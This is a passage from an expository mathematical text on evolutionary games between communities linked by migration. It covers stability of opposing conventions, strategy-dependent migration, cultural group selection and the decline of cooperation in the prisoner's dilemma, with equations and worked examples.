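If everyone uses A, or everyone uses B, the population is at rest and stable at any rate of migration. But the communities might also settle on opposite conventions. To find such states, set z_a = z and z_b = 1 − z, and write k = 2q − 1 for the excess of local encounters over outside ones. The square bracket becomes k(2z − 1), and the equation reduces to

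ż = (2z − 1) [vk z(1 − z) − m].

Apart from the even mix z = 1/2, the population is at rest where

z(1 − z) = m / (vk).

Since z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, opposite conventions can balance only if k is positive and m is below vk/4.

The balance is stable if two kinds of disturbance both shrink. In the first, the share of A rises in a and falls by the same amount in b. The communities remain mirror images, so the equation for ż still applies. Under it, the disturbance shrinks at the rate vk − 4m, which is positive whenever the balance exists.

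In the second, the share of A rises by a small amount u in both communities. Migration offers no resistance, because the difference between the communities has not changed. Selection has two effects on u in community a. A's payoff lead over B grows by 2vu, which reinforces the shift, while z(1 − z) falls by (2z − 1)u, which weakens selection for A. Together they give

u̇ = [2v z(1 − z) − vk(2z − 1)²] u = [2m/k − (vk − 4m)] u,

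and community b gives the same rate. The shift dies out only if

m < vk² / (4k + 2).

Every small disturbance is a combination of these two kinds, so opposite conventions are stable below this limit and unstable above it. For v = 1, the limits are:

| Share of encounters at home (q) | Opposite conventions exist for m below | They are stable for m below | Shares of A at the stability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
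| 1 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 79% and 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.123 | 81% and 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.082 | 84% and 16% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 92% and 8% |
| 0.5 | none | none | |

Encounters with outsiders sharply lower the highest migration rate at which the two conventions can coexist. When k, the excess of local encounters, is small, this limit is close to vk²/2, so halving k cuts the limit to about a quarter. At q = 1/2, payoffs are population-wide, and the two conventions cannot coexist at any positive migration rate.

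With q = 0.8 and m = 0.05, A's share settles at about 91% in community a and 9% in the other. In community a, migration removes users of A at a rate of 0.041, and selection replaces them at the same rate because users of A earn 0.745 there and users of B earn 0.255. The local difference survives even though the average payoff is 0.70 and everyone would earn 1 if both communities used the same convention.

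Karlin and McGregor (1972), in *Application of Method of Small Parameters to Multi-Niche Population Genetic Models*, analysed the genetic counterpart of the case q = 1. Individuals with two copies of the same gene variant have fitness 1, and those with one copy of each have fitness 1 − s. A variant therefore has the highest fitness when paired with a copy of itself, as in a coordination game with v = s. Opposite states exist for m below s/4 and are stable if s > 6m − 4m². For small s, the stability condition is close to m < s/6, which matches the limit above. For s = 0.3, the exact limit is 0.052 instead of 0.050 because the model has discrete generations. Campbell (1980), in *The effect of migration and recombination on the equilibrium structure of populations*, notes that Bazykin also studied such symmetric states in 1972.

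### How a local difference ends

As migration increases, the balance between the two conventions becomes unstable before either community reaches an even mix. With q = 0.8, A's shares are still 84% and 16% at that point. At m = 0.1, the shares could in principle stay at 79% and 21%, but if either convention gained a lead in the population as a whole, that lead would double about every five units of time until the convention had taken over both communities. If migration later fell back to 0.05, the lost convention would not return, because a uniform population is stable at every rate of migration.

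Even when migration is below the limit, a large enough shock can end the difference between the communities. Karlin and McGregor found nine rest points when migration is weak. Four are stable: two uniform states and two with opposite conventions. The other five are unstable and lie on the boundaries between the stable states' basins of attraction. In the game with q = 0.8 and m = 0.05, one of these unstable states has 94% A-users in community a and 29% in b. The share in b is normally 9%. If a shock raised it to 25%, it would fall back to 9%, but if a shock raised it to 35%, A would take over b as well.

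When the conventions are not equally good, too much migration also determines which one wins. In the earlier coordination game, users of A earn 4 with each other, users of B earn 3 with each other, and A needs 60% of a population to spread. If everyone in a starts with A, everyone in b starts with B, and all encounters are local, numerical solutions show that both conventions survive for m below about 0.217. Just below this limit, about 80% of a and 6% of b use A. Above it, B takes over both communities, and members of a end up earning 3 instead of the 4 they would have earned without migration.

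A's higher threshold makes it vulnerable. If the threshold were 50% and payoff differences changed just as fast with the strategy mix, the conventions would survive migration up to 0.417.

### Weak migration in general

The survival of opposite conventions under weak migration follows a general principle. Karlin and McGregor (1972) proved in *Polymorphisms for Genetic and Ecological Systems with Weak Coupling* that if each separate community has a stable state, a small enough amount of migration leaves the combined population near those states.

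Their simplest theorem concerns two types in two communities with discrete generations. Suppose that, close to the stable states, selection shrinks any deviation to at most a fraction C of its size in each generation. Let ε be the sum of the two communities' deviations, and let fractions m_1 and m_2 of the communities be newcomers in each generation. Selection then reduces ε to at most Cε, and migration adds at most m_1 + m_2. The total can never exceed ε if

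m_1 + m_2 < (1 − C) ε.

For example, if deviations shrink by 10% per generation and the newcomers' fractions add up to less than 0.01, the communities stay within a total distance of 0.1 from the states they would have had in isolation. The actual limit on migration may be much higher, since the proof assumes that migration always does the most damage possible.

This argument shows that the population stays in a small region, but not that it settles at a stable point there. To show that, Karlin and McGregor also require the equations to be smooth and all small deviations in the separate communities to shrink at a geometric rate. Unstable rest points have no such guarantee, and one on the edge of the possible states, where some type is absent, can move outside them and disappear.

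The principle also limits how many conventions can coexist. Karlin and McGregor consider three gene variants that each do best when paired with their own kind. With slight migration, two communities with the same fitnesses cannot hold all three variants in a stable state, but three communities can, with a different variant dominating each. The starting state determines which variant dominates each community. Karlin and McGregor suggest that founders and early accidents might explain why neighbouring populations of land snails differ in shell colour and banding although their habitats look alike.

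These results assume infinitely large communities. In a finite community, chance can eventually carry a newcomer's strategy past the threshold. Lessard (2024), in *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games*, studies finite communities in which migration is so rare that one strategy takes over a community before the next migrant arrives. Local differences then last a long time but not forever. If a strategy is risk dominant in the game with payoffs averaged over communities, and it starts with a single player, its chance of taking over the whole population is greater than its initial share.

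### Strong migration

If people move much faster than selection acts, the communities' compositions become nearly equal before selection has changed them much. Let α_ab be the rate at which newcomers from b arrive in a, per member of a, and α_ba the rate in the other direction. Migration alone leaves the weighted average

ȳ = π_a z_a + π_b z_b, where π_a = α_ba / (α_ab + α_ba) and π_b = 1 − π_a,

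unchanged. Both compositions move to this average, and selection then acts on them as on a single population. If the game differs between the communities, the payoffs in this single population are averages with the same weights. Lessard calls the result an effective game matrix and proves the corresponding limit for any number of large communities connected by migration, when selection is weak. A community's weight is the share of time that a line of ancestors, followed back far enough, spends there.

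A community thus has more weight if its emigrants make up a large part of the other community and it receives few newcomers. When equal numbers move in both directions, each community is weighted by its size. In the coordination game, A needs more than 60% to win. Two communities of equal size that start with opposite conventions mix to 50% A, so B wins. If the community that starts with A had 70% of the population, the mix would be 70% A, and A would win.

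### When the places themselves differ

So far both communities have played the same game, and their differences came from their histories. Communities can also differ because their environments favour different strategies. Karlin and McGregor showed that migration can then eliminate one of the strategies, contrary to the statistician P. A. P. Moran's suggestion that both could persist at any migration rate.

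Bürger gives a simple example, due to Eyland. The first strategy earns s_a more than the second in community a and s_b more in b, whatever anyone else does. If s_a is positive and s_b is negative, both strategies persist exactly when

−1 < α_ab / s_a + α_ba / s_b < 1.

Suppose the first strategy has an advantage of 0.2 in community a, the second has an advantage of 0.1 in community b, and migration occurs at the same rate m in both directions. Both strategies persist if m is below 0.2. At m = 0.1, the first strategy makes up 87% of community a and 63% of community b. At m = 0.2 or higher, it takes over both communities because its advantage in a is larger than its disadvantage in b. If the two advantages were equal, both strategies would persist at every migration rate.

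This outcome does not depend on the starting state, as long as both strategies are present. The losing strategy fades gradually as migration approaches the limit. If migration then fell, the strategy could spread again from a few survivors, unlike a convention that has lost its majority.

Migration can favour a strategy that is not the best in any community. Suppose one specialist earns 1 in community a and 0 in community b, another earns 0 in a and 1 in b, and a generalist earns u in both, with u between 0 and 1. Without migration, each specialist takes over the community where it earns 1. Bürger cites a result of Nagylaki and Lou that the generalist takes over if u is at least 1/2 and the whole population mixes in every generation.

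In the continuous equations with equal migration, one can calculate how much movement this takes. When only the specialists are present, each has a share of

½ [1 + √(1 + 4m²)] − m

in its own community, and this is also the average payoff. A few generalists therefore spread if u is greater than this expression, which for u above 1/2 means

m > u(1 − u) / (2u − 1).

For u = 0.6, the limit is a migration rate of 1.2. Above it, generalists can invade a population of specialists, but specialists cannot invade a population of generalists. Below it, the reverse is true. If u is less than 1/2, the generalist disappears at any migration rate, because the average payoff of the two specialists is higher than the generalist's in both places.

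### Evolutionary stability across communities

A single population has one definition of an evolutionarily stable state, but with several communities one must also specify where the deviation occurs and whose payoff counts. Ben Khalifa, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games in Interacting Communities*, distinguish three levels. They imagine a small group of mutants who use a different mix of strategies from the rest of their community:

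- A state is **strongly** stable if, when mutants appear in all communities at once, the incumbents earn more than the mutants in each community where the two behave differently.
- It is **intermediately** stable if the incumbents earn more than the mutants when one adds up the payoffs over all communities.
- It is **weakly** stable if the incumbents earn more when mutants appear in only one community.

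Strong stability implies intermediate stability, which implies weak stability. Nobody moves between communities in this model, but each community can have its own payoffs and its own share q_h of local encounters. The total number of encounters between two communities must be the same whichever community's encounters are counted, so a smaller community has proportionally more outside encounters per member.

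With two strategies in each of two communities, a state in which both communities mix their strategies can never be strongly stable. To see why, let L_a measure how much the first strategy's payoff lead in a grows with its share among local opponents, and let L_ab measure the same for opponents from b. If the mutants use the first strategy more often than the incumbents by u in a and by w in b, the incumbents' advantage in a is proportional to

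−q_a L_a u² − (1 − q_a) L_ab u w.

If L_a is negative, the first term is positive. But mutants who deviate only slightly in a and strongly in b, in the right direction, make the second term negative and larger in magnitude than the first. Mutants in b thus change payoffs in a so that the mutants in a gain. At a mixed equilibrium, the incumbents have no initial payoff lead to offset this change.

Weak stability avoids the problem because either u or w is zero, so it requires only that L_a and L_b be negative. For intermediate stability, the sum over both communities must be positive, which requires in addition that

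4 q_a q_b L_a L_b > [(1 − q_a) L_ab + (1 − q_b) L_ba]².

Under the replicator equation, a mixed state with negative L_a and L_b is asymptotically stable if q_a q_b L_a L_b exceeds (1 − q_a)(1 − q_b) L_ab L_ba. Every intermediately stable mixed state meets this condition, but some weakly stable ones do not. A population may therefore stay at a state that fails the strong test. Stable mixed states are uncommon in random games. When Song and colleagues drew all payoffs independently, within and between two populations, 21.6% of the games had an equilibrium where both populations mix, and that equilibrium was stable in a quarter of those games.

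Ben Khalifa and colleagues apply their definitions to a hawk-dove game in which one community is more aggressive. The territory is worth 4, and a fight within either community costs 6. In a fight between communities, the cost is 5 for the hawk from the aggressive community and 9 for its opponent. When doves from different communities meet, the one from the aggressive community gets 70% of the territory. If 70% of the aggressive community's encounters and 60% of the other's are local, the equilibrium is intermediately stable and has about 73% hawks in the aggressive community and 42% in the other. In isolation, both communities would have 67% hawks, so the difference comes entirely from contact between them.

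This equilibrium becomes unstable if every encounter affects payoffs with a delay of more than about 2.4 time units, and the shares of hawks then oscillate permanently. Delaying only the effects of encounters between communities does not destabilise it.

If the example includes migration and newcomers take on the payoffs of their new community, then with m = 0.1 in both directions, hawks make up about 68% of one community and 53% of the other. The difference shrinks but does not disappear, because in this game hawks earn less as they become more common.

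When most encounters are between communities, the communities can instead specialise. If all encounters in the example are between communities, one community plays only hawk and the other only dove, and either community can take either role. Such a state is strongly stable, because anyone who switched strategy would get a lower payoff.

In a symmetric game where two people earn v for playing different strategies and nothing for playing the same one, the two communities can hold opposite states if q is below 1/2. These states satisfy z(1 − z) = m / (v|k|). They exist only when the migration rate m is below v|k|/4, and they are stable throughout that range. As m approaches this limit, both communities gradually approach an even mix.

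### A replicator equation for several patches, derived from an epidemic

The coupled equations assume that payoffs are local and that migration only mixes the strategies. According to Madec and Gjini's *Derivation of a spatial replicator system with environmental heterogeneity* (2025), Bratus and colleagues have questioned the first assumption, arguing that the average in a replicator equation should cover all individuals. Madec and Gjini start from an epidemic model in which several strains of a disease spread among hosts who move between patches, and they derive a replicator equation with local payoffs from it instead of assuming either form.

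A host can carry no strain, one or two, and can catch the disease again after recovering. The derivation has two steps. First, suppose that all strains are identical and nobody moves. The shares of hosts with one strain, I_p, and with two, D_p, then settle at levels that depend on the conditions in patch p, but the strains can divide these infections among themselves in any proportion. Next, let the strains differ slightly and let hosts move slowly, both in proportion to a small number ε. The total level of infection stays close to its equilibrium, while the strains' shares of it change on a time scale of 1/ε. In the limit of small ε, they follow

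ż_ip = Θ_p z_ip (r_ip − r̄_p) + d Σ_k d_pk c_pk (z_ik − z_ip).

Here the strains are the strategies. The payoff r_ip depends on how well strain i invades hosts that carry the other strains in patch p, and Θ_p is the local speed of selection. The constant d sets the overall rate of movement, and d_pk describes the link between patches p and k.

The factor c_pk is new. It equals 1 if the patches have the same conditions. Otherwise, with T_p = I_p + D_p for all infected hosts in patch p,

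c_pk = [(T_p + I_p) I_k + 2 T_p D_k] / (2T_p² − I_p D_p).

If double infections are impossible, this reduces to T_k / T_p, the ratio of infection levels. Travellers from a heavily infected patch are more likely to carry a strain, and each carrier who arrives in a lightly infected patch makes up a larger share of the infections there.

Suppose 50% of hosts in the first patch are infected, 25% with one strain and 25% with two. In the second patch, 20% are infected, 16% with one strain and 4% with two. Migration then changes the strain mix 2.58 times as fast in the second patch as it would if the patches were alike, but only 0.37 times as fast in the first. An uneven environment therefore makes the effect of migration one-sided, even when equal numbers of hosts travel each way. If movement is fast compared with selection among the strains but slow compared with infection, the weights from the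 strong-migration limit apply. The first patch then counts for 88% of the common mix and the second for 12%, which gives strains from the first patch a large initial advantage.

The approximation holds over any fixed length of slow time, so the very long run needs a separate argument. It also requires that the disease could persist in every patch without migration. In a patch where it would die out, there is no local level of infection for the strains to divide, so z_ip is undefined. Madec and Gjini also assume that movement does not change the density of hosts in any patch, and they leave open what happens when it does.

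## Migration toward places where one's strategy earns more

If migrants are a representative sample of the community they leave, two communities playing the coordination game with payoffs 4, 0 / 2, 3 can keep opposite conventions only when few people move between them. If people instead move to wherever their own strategy earns more, players of A leave places where A is rare and gather where it is common, so migration makes the communities more different.

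### Two habitats

In *Population dynamics with a stable efficient equilibrium*, Jacek Miękisz and Tadeusz Płatkowski model a population that plays the same game in two habitats, 1 and 2. Individuals play only against others in their own habitat. Strategy A earns a against A and b against B, while strategy B earns c against A and d against B. The payoffs satisfy a > d > c, d > b and a + b < c + d, which makes A payoff dominant and B risk dominant. Individuals inherit their parent's strategy and never change it.

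Let z_1 and z_2 be the shares of A-players in the two habitats, and η_1 and η_2 the habitats' shares of the whole population. In habitat h, A-players earn r_Ah = a z_h + b(1 − z_h) and B-players earn r_Bh = c z_h + d(1 − z_h). At rate 1, each player in habitat 1 dies and leaves a number of offspring equal to their payoff, so a strategy grows at a per-capita rate equal to its payoff minus one. In habitat 2, births and deaths occur ρ times as fast. Players also move to the habitat where their strategy earns more, at a rate of γ times the difference between its payoffs in the two habitats.

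Suppose that A is more common in habitat 1, and let D = z_1 − z_2. An A-player then earns (a − b)D more in habitat 1 than in habitat 2, while a B-player earns (d − c)D more in habitat 2. The two kinds of players therefore move in opposite directions, and the compositions follow

ż_1 = (1 − z_1) {z_1 (r_A1 − r_B1) + γD [(d − c) z_1 + (a − b) z_2 η_2/η_1]},
ż_2 = z_2 {ρ(1 − z_2)(r_A2 − r_B2) − γD [(a − b)(1 − z_2) + (d − c)(1 − z_1) η_1/η_2]}.

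The terms with γ raise z_1 and lower z_2. Selection lowers both shares if both are below A's threshold, which is 60% in the game with payoffs 4, 0 / 2, 3.

If habitat 1 starts with 50% A-players and habitat 2 with 20%, B-players earn more than A-players in both, and without migration A would disappear. But A-players earn 2.0 in habitat 1 and only 0.8 in habitat 2, so those in habitat 2 move to habitat 1. B-players earn 2.5 in habitat 1 and 2.8 in habitat 2, so they move the other way. If this sorting is fast enough, the share of A-players in habitat 1 passes 60%, after which selection favours A there.

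### How fast people must move

Miękisz and Płatkowski prove that habitat 1 ends up with only A-players and habitat 2 with only B-players if

γ [z_1(0) − z_2(0)] > max[(d − b)/(d − c), ρ(a − c)/(a − b)],

where z_1(0) and z_2(0) are the initial shares. To see why, leave out the terms with η_1 and η_2, which only help the sorting. In habitat 1, B's payoff lead is never more than d − b, so A gains there if γ(d − c)D is larger than that. In habitat 2, A's payoff lead is never more than a − c, so A loses there if γ(a − b)D exceeds ρ(a − c). When both conditions hold, D grows, so they continue to hold.

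In the example, with ρ = 1, the right-hand side is 3, the larger of 3 and 0.5. The initial difference is 0.3, so the theorem requires γ to be above 10. At γ = 10, A-players would initially leave habitat 2 at a rate of 12, which is 12 times as often as they reproduce.

This is far more movement than the example needs, because the proof assumes the worst possible payoffs. At the actual starting point, B's lead in habitat 1 is 0.5 instead of 3. The same inequalities show that any γ above 5/3 is enough, whatever the habitats' sizes. At that rate, A-players leave habitat 2 about twice as often as they reproduce, and B-players leave habitat 1 half as often.

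An initial difference between the habitats remains necessary. If both start with the same composition, nobody has a reason to move, and B takes over from any start below 60%. If habitat 2 has no A-players at all, the equation for habitat 1 reduces to

ż_1 = z_1(1 − z_1)[(5 + γ)z_1 − 3],

and migration lowers A's threshold there from 60% to 3/(5 + γ). For γ = 10, the threshold is 20%. In lecture notes, Miękisz calls the efficient equilibrium almost globally stable in this model, but that is too strong for any fixed rate of migration. A still disappears from both habitats if it starts out rare enough in each.

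Migration enlarges A's basin of attraction, so Miękisz and Płatkowski suggest that it might also help A in models with random mistakes, which often favour the risk-dominant convention. They leave the model with mistakes for later work.

### Why the efficient habitat grows

Sorting alone does not make A more common, since migrants keep their strategies. Suppose the habitats start with equal numbers and people move so fast that sorting is complete before anyone reproduces. Habitat 1 then contains all the A-players, 35% of the population, and habitat 2 contains all the B-players, the other 65%. A-players now earn 4 and B-players earn 3, so A reaches half of the population after 0.6 units of time and 99% after 5.2.

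A's eventual takeover therefore depends on births. If the population were closed and payoffs determined whom people copied within their habitat, the equations for the compositions would be the same for ρ = 1, and the habitats would still become all-A and all-B, but their sizes would then stop changing. B-players in habitat 2 would stay because B earns 3 there and only 2 in habitat 1, so the two conventions would coexist.

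Faster reproduction in habitat 2 can also reduce A's share of the whole population. A habitat with only A-players grows at rate a − 1, and one with only B-players grows at rate ρ(d − 1). In the example, habitat 1 eventually holds nearly everyone if ρ is below 1.5. If ρ were 2, habitat 1 would still become all-A, since the condition on γ would be unchanged. But habitat 2 would grow at rate 4 and habitat 1 at rate 3, so A's share of the whole population would shrink toward zero.

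Growth has no limit in this model. If crowding reduced payoffs in the larger habitat, A-players might lose their lead before displacing the others.

The model also assumes that players know what their own strategy earns in the other habitat but don't respond to what the other strategy earns there. A B-player, for example, never responds to A earning 4 there. This makes sense for animals that inherit their behaviour and can sample both places. People who can see how well others live elsewhere might instead copy them, or move there and adopt the local behaviour. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson have studied both possibilities.

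### Copying better-off neighbours

Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, model people who can copy members of other groups. Collins (2012), in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, recounts one of their examples, which concerns drinking. Some people drink because they give little weight to the long-term harm. Puritans disapprove of drinking, which makes it less rewarding, so groups of puritans drink less and are better off than groups of tolerant people. Puritans and tolerant people also annoy each other, so each norm does best where it is already common.

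Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, simulated a closely related model. Let z_h now be the share of group h that follows the group-beneficial norm. Those who follow it earn r_Nh and those who follow the old norm earn r_Oh, where

r_Oh = 1 + g z_h, r_Nh = 1 + g z_h + s(z_h − θ).

Everyone in the group gains g z_h, whichever norm they follow. The new norm earns more than the old one when its share is above θ. In each period, a person observes one other person, who belongs to another group with probability ν, and copies them with probability

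½ [1 + β(their payoff − one's own payoff)].

The constant β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. If the groups are large and all outside observations are of group k, then z_h changes in each period by

(1 − ν)βs z_h(1 − z_h)(z_h − θ) + (ν/2){z_k − z_h + βg(z_k − z_h)² + βs[(1 − z_h)z_k(z_k − θ) + z_h(1 − z_k)(z_h − θ)]}.

The group benefit g appears only in the term βg(z_k − z_h)². It makes no difference within a group, because every member receives it, but between groups it makes members of the better-off group more attractive to copy. It therefore favours the new norm in both groups, regardless of which group has more followers of that norm.

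The Cultural Evolution Society's *Coordination and norms*, a teaching unit based on the 2002 paper, simulates two groups with g = 1, s = 1.5 and θ = 1/3, but with an S-shaped copying rule. The new norm starts at 60% in the first group and 10% in the second. It takes over the first group, but does not spread in the second if 1% of observations are of outsiders. At 2%, it takes over both groups. The equations for infinitely large groups give a minimum of about 2.4%, so chance fluctuations probably helped the norm pass its threshold in the second group.

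With more than two groups, whether a new norm spreads depends on the pattern of contact between them. Suppose the payoffs are the same, copying follows the linear rule with β = 0.4, and the groups form a row in which each observes its two neighbours equally often. If one group follows the new norm, the norm spreads from neighbour to neighbour along the row once ν exceeds about 4.3%. Without the group benefit, ν would have to exceed about 6%.

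Suppose instead that people observe one of the 499 other groups at random. In a group without the norm, only one in 499 observations of outsiders is then of the group that has it. The norm gains a few followers everywhere but never reaches a third of any new group. The first group keeps the norm only if less than about 22% of its observations are of outsiders. Boyd and colleagues describe the same stalemate when copying is strong and groups observe one another at random.

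Neighbourly contact is not always enough either. Consider a group with one neighbour that follows the norm entirely and one that does not follow it at all. When the norm's share in the group reaches θ, both norms earn the same there, so outside observations must push the share any higher. They do so only if

βs(1 − θ)² + βg[(1 − θ)² + θ²] > 2θ − 1.

A norm with θ below one half always meets this condition if g is not negative. The game with payoffs 4, 0 / 2, 3 does not meet it. In this game, s = 5, θ = 0.6 and g = −1, since B-players earn less when more people play A. Copying probabilities must lie between zero and one, so β can be at most 0.25. The left side is then at most 0.07, and the right side is 0.2. A therefore cannot advance along the row, although everyone would be better off with it. Sufficiently fast sorting and growth, however, would allow A to win in the same game.

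The first people to copy the new norm also make a mistake. In the teaching example, a person in the second group earns 1 with the old norm and sees outsiders earning 3, but would earn only 0.5 by adopting the new norm alone. The Cultural Evolution Society argues that, given the psychological evidence, it is reasonable to assume people copy success even from a different social setting. People must also recognise which norm makes the other group successful.

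Finally, some group must adopt the norm first. Boyd and colleagues suggest this could happen by chance or because people copy it along with another successful trait. For example, if fishing became a village's main source of food, villagers who copied the fishermen might also pick up their habit of cooperating.

### When copying is weak, and when groups die out

The population biologists Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, with several colleagues, disputed the claim that culture makes group-beneficial behaviour easier to establish. In their models, copying responds only weakly to payoffs, and contact with other groups soon erases most differences between them. What differences remain come from chance in small groups, where people tend to share a norm because they acquired it from the same source. Boyd and colleagues state the condition for a rare norm to spread in that case as

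sθ < R(s + νg) / [1 − R(1 − ν)], where R = 1/[nν(2 − ν)]

and n is the number of people in a group. With s = 0.2, θ = 0.25, g = 1 and ν = 0.02, the left side is 0.05. The right side is 0.074 in groups of 100 but only 0.006 in groups of 1,000, so the norm can spread only in the smaller groups.

Strong copying preserves differences between groups of any size. In another simulation, Boyd and colleagues therefore let the norm spread through the extinction and resettlement of groups. They used 50 groups of 1,000 people, and one group started with the norm. A group without the norm had a 1.5% chance of dying out each period, and this risk fell as the norm became more common in the group. Members of a single surviving group resettled each empty place. The norm spread through the population even though people observed all the other groups at random.

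Boyd and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about facts rather than logic, and depends on how fast people adopt local norms compared with how fast contact mixes them. They point out that new practices often spread through a group in less than a generation and that neighbouring peoples a few kilometres apart can have very different moral systems. This evidence supports strong copying in general, but the speed probably differs between norms.

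### Moving to better-off communities

The second mechanism is the subject of Boyd and Richerson (2009), *Voting with your feet*. People move to groups where payoffs are higher, and the newcomers can then adopt the local norm. A simple version in the notation used for the two habitats shows how this works. The population is closed, and people copy only within their own community. They move between communities 1 and 2 at a rate that depends on the difference in average payoffs, G = r̄_1 − r̄_2. The size of community 1 then changes at the rate

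η̇_1 = λη_2(1 + σG) − λη_1(1 − σG),

where λ is the basic rate of movement and σ measures how strongly payoffs affect it. In the game with payoffs 4, 0 / 2, 3, the compositions follow

ż_1 = z_1(1 − z_1)(5z_1 − 3) − λ(1 + σG)(η_2/η_1)(z_1 − z_2),
ż_2 = z_2(1 − z_2)(5z_2 − 3) + λ(1 − σG)(η_1/η_2)(z_1 − z_2).

This migration is strategy-independent. Unlike the movers in Miękisz and Płatkowski's model, these people look for a prosperous community, even if their own strategy earns little there.

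Suppose that everyone in community 1 plays A and everyone in community 2 plays B. If λ is small, newcomers to either community soon adopt the local convention, G stays close to 1, and the sizes settle at

η_1 = (1 + σ)/2, η_2 = (1 − σ)/2.

When σ = 0.5, about 75% of the population ends up in community 1 and plays A, regardless of how many people lived there at first. The better convention is more common, but the other survives as long as some people move to the poorer community.

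Faster movement can destroy the prosperity that attracts people. With λ = 0.5 and equal initial sizes, newcomers arrive in community 1 at a rate of 0.75 per member, and at first all of them play B. They arrive faster than they learn A, and in numerical solutions B takes over both communities. If 80% of the population starts in community 1, the newcomers are few compared with the residents, and A takes over both communities instead. The initial sizes determine the outcome when movement is fast, but not when it is slow.

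The benefit of migration therefore depends on how quickly newcomers assimilate. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (2018) finds a similar dependence when cooperation is advantageous only where it is common enough. The group keeps cooperating despite migration if people strongly favour copying the behaviour with the higher payoff, but cooperation declines to zero if this preference is weak.

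### Is this group selection?

Boyd and Richerson call the spread of norms from successful groups a form of cultural group selection. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) hold that heritable variation can exist at any level of organisation, and they apply the term to selection at any level above the individual. In a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Henrich argues that separating selection into levels is a useful accounting tool, for example when groups die out or people migrate toward economic success.

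Many biologists distrust group selection, largely because behaviour that costs the individual tends to disappear within every group while migration erases the differences between groups. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, argue that this criticism does not apply to selection among several stable equilibria. In that case, individuals do better by following the norm that is common in their own group, so local selection maintains the differences between groups. They doubt that selection among equilibria is important in genetic evolution.

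Collins likes many of the models but rejects the label. Collins argues that if a norm spreads inside a group after its members have copied outsiders, this shows some individual benefit, and it is unclear at which level selection is acting. Collins also complains that Boyd and Richerson introduce separate levels but don't carry the separation through, and prefers the term "cultural group dynamics". Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, instead distinguishes processes that act on groups (wars between them and differences in their birth rates) from decisions by individuals (copying successful groups and moving to them). In Smith's view, the result of these decisions may be called cultural selection, but it involves no selection in terms of biological fitness.

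One can carry out the missing separation for the models above. A's share of the whole population changes at the rate

ẏ_A = Σ_h η̇_h z_h + Σ_h η_h ż_h.

The first sum comes from changes in the communities' sizes, and the second from changes inside them. In the habitat example with equal initial sizes, births at first contribute −0.01 to the first sum and −0.22 to the second. Once people have fully sorted themselves, births contribute +0.23 to the first sum and nothing to the second. The final rise of A therefore comes entirely from one group growing faster than another, so this is the clearest case for the label.

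When people copy their neighbours and nobody moves, the first sum is always zero, so by this measure there is no selection between groups. Richerson and colleagues could reply that a group also reproduces when outsiders copy its members, and that outsiders do this more often because of the group benefit g, which has no effect inside a group.

Slow migration to better-off communities falls between these cases. Almost all of A's gain appears in the first sum, because community 1 grows while its composition hardly changes. Yet A gains a player only when a newcomer to community 1 switches from B to A, which newcomers do because A earns more there.

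However, individual benefit explains only part of how a norm spreads by copying. Until the norm's share in a new group reaches θ, adopters earn less than their neighbours who do not adopt it, and it keeps spreading only because people copy the better-off group. Above θ, adopters earn more than the others in their group, so the norm would take over even if nobody copied outsiders.

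## Cooperation when people can move

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, unlike a group-beneficial norm, has no threshold above which it sustains itself, so it dies out when communities are very large and migration does not depend on strategy.

### Why cooperation dies out in large communities

Let z_h be the share of cooperators in community h, and let α_hk again be the rate at which newcomers arrive in h from k, per member of h. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 3, 0 / 5, 1, defectors earn 1 + z_h more than cooperators if all encounters are local, so

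ż_h = −z_h(1 − z_h)(1 + z_h) + Σ_k α_hk (z_k − z_h).

Selection lowers the share of cooperators in the community where it is highest, and migration cannot raise it because migrants come from communities where the share is no higher. Whatever the pattern of migration, the highest share therefore falls at least as fast as in a single undivided population, where cooperators went from 99% to 1% in about 6.6 units of time. The only exception is an all-cooperator community that no defector ever reaches.

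Migration can still help cooperators in the less cooperative communities for a while. Suppose two communities of equal size have 90% and 10% cooperators, and newcomers replace members of each at a rate of 0.2. The share of cooperators initially rises by 0.061 per unit of time in the second community but falls by 0.331 in the first.

Copying outsiders does not stop cooperation from declining either, if people are more likely to copy someone the more that person out-earns them. Let h be the community with the most cooperators and k any other. A defector from h can switch to cooperation after meeting a cooperator from k, and a cooperator from h can switch to defection after meeting a defector from k. The second kind of meeting is at least as common, because h has at least as many cooperators as k. It also leads to copying more often, because defectors out-earn cooperators in both communities.

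### A temporary rise

Cooperation can nevertheless spread in the population as a whole while it declines in every community. Suppose payoffs are birth rates, nobody moves, and the two communities again start at equal size with 90% and 10% cooperators. The average payoff is 2.89 in the first and 1.29 in the second, so the first grows faster:

| Time | Cooperators in the first community | Cooperators in the second | First community's share of the population | Cooperators overall |
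|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 6% | 69% | 56% |
| 1 | 60% | 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 1% | 93% | 25% |

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. At the start, the difference in growth adds 0.32 per unit of time to the overall share of cooperators, while selection within the communities subtracts only 0.135. But the rise cannot last, because the overall share cannot exceed the highest share in any community, which falls below 1% within 5.3 units of time.

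Cooperation can keep rising only if something keeps producing communities with many cooperators. Migration that doesn't depend on strategy works against this by making communities more alike. Cooperation can therefore last only if at least one premise of this argument fails.

### When defection does not always pay

One premise is that defectors always earn more. It fails if the same two people play several times and can respond to each other's behaviour. Schweitzer and Behera (2012), in *Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, studied the same prisoner's dilemma but let each pair play it four times. Their main comparison is between players who always defect and players of tit-for-tat, who cooperate in the first round and then copy the opponent's previous move. The average payoffs per round are:

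| Payoff to | against tit-for-tat | against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 0.75 |
| Always defect | 2 | 1 |

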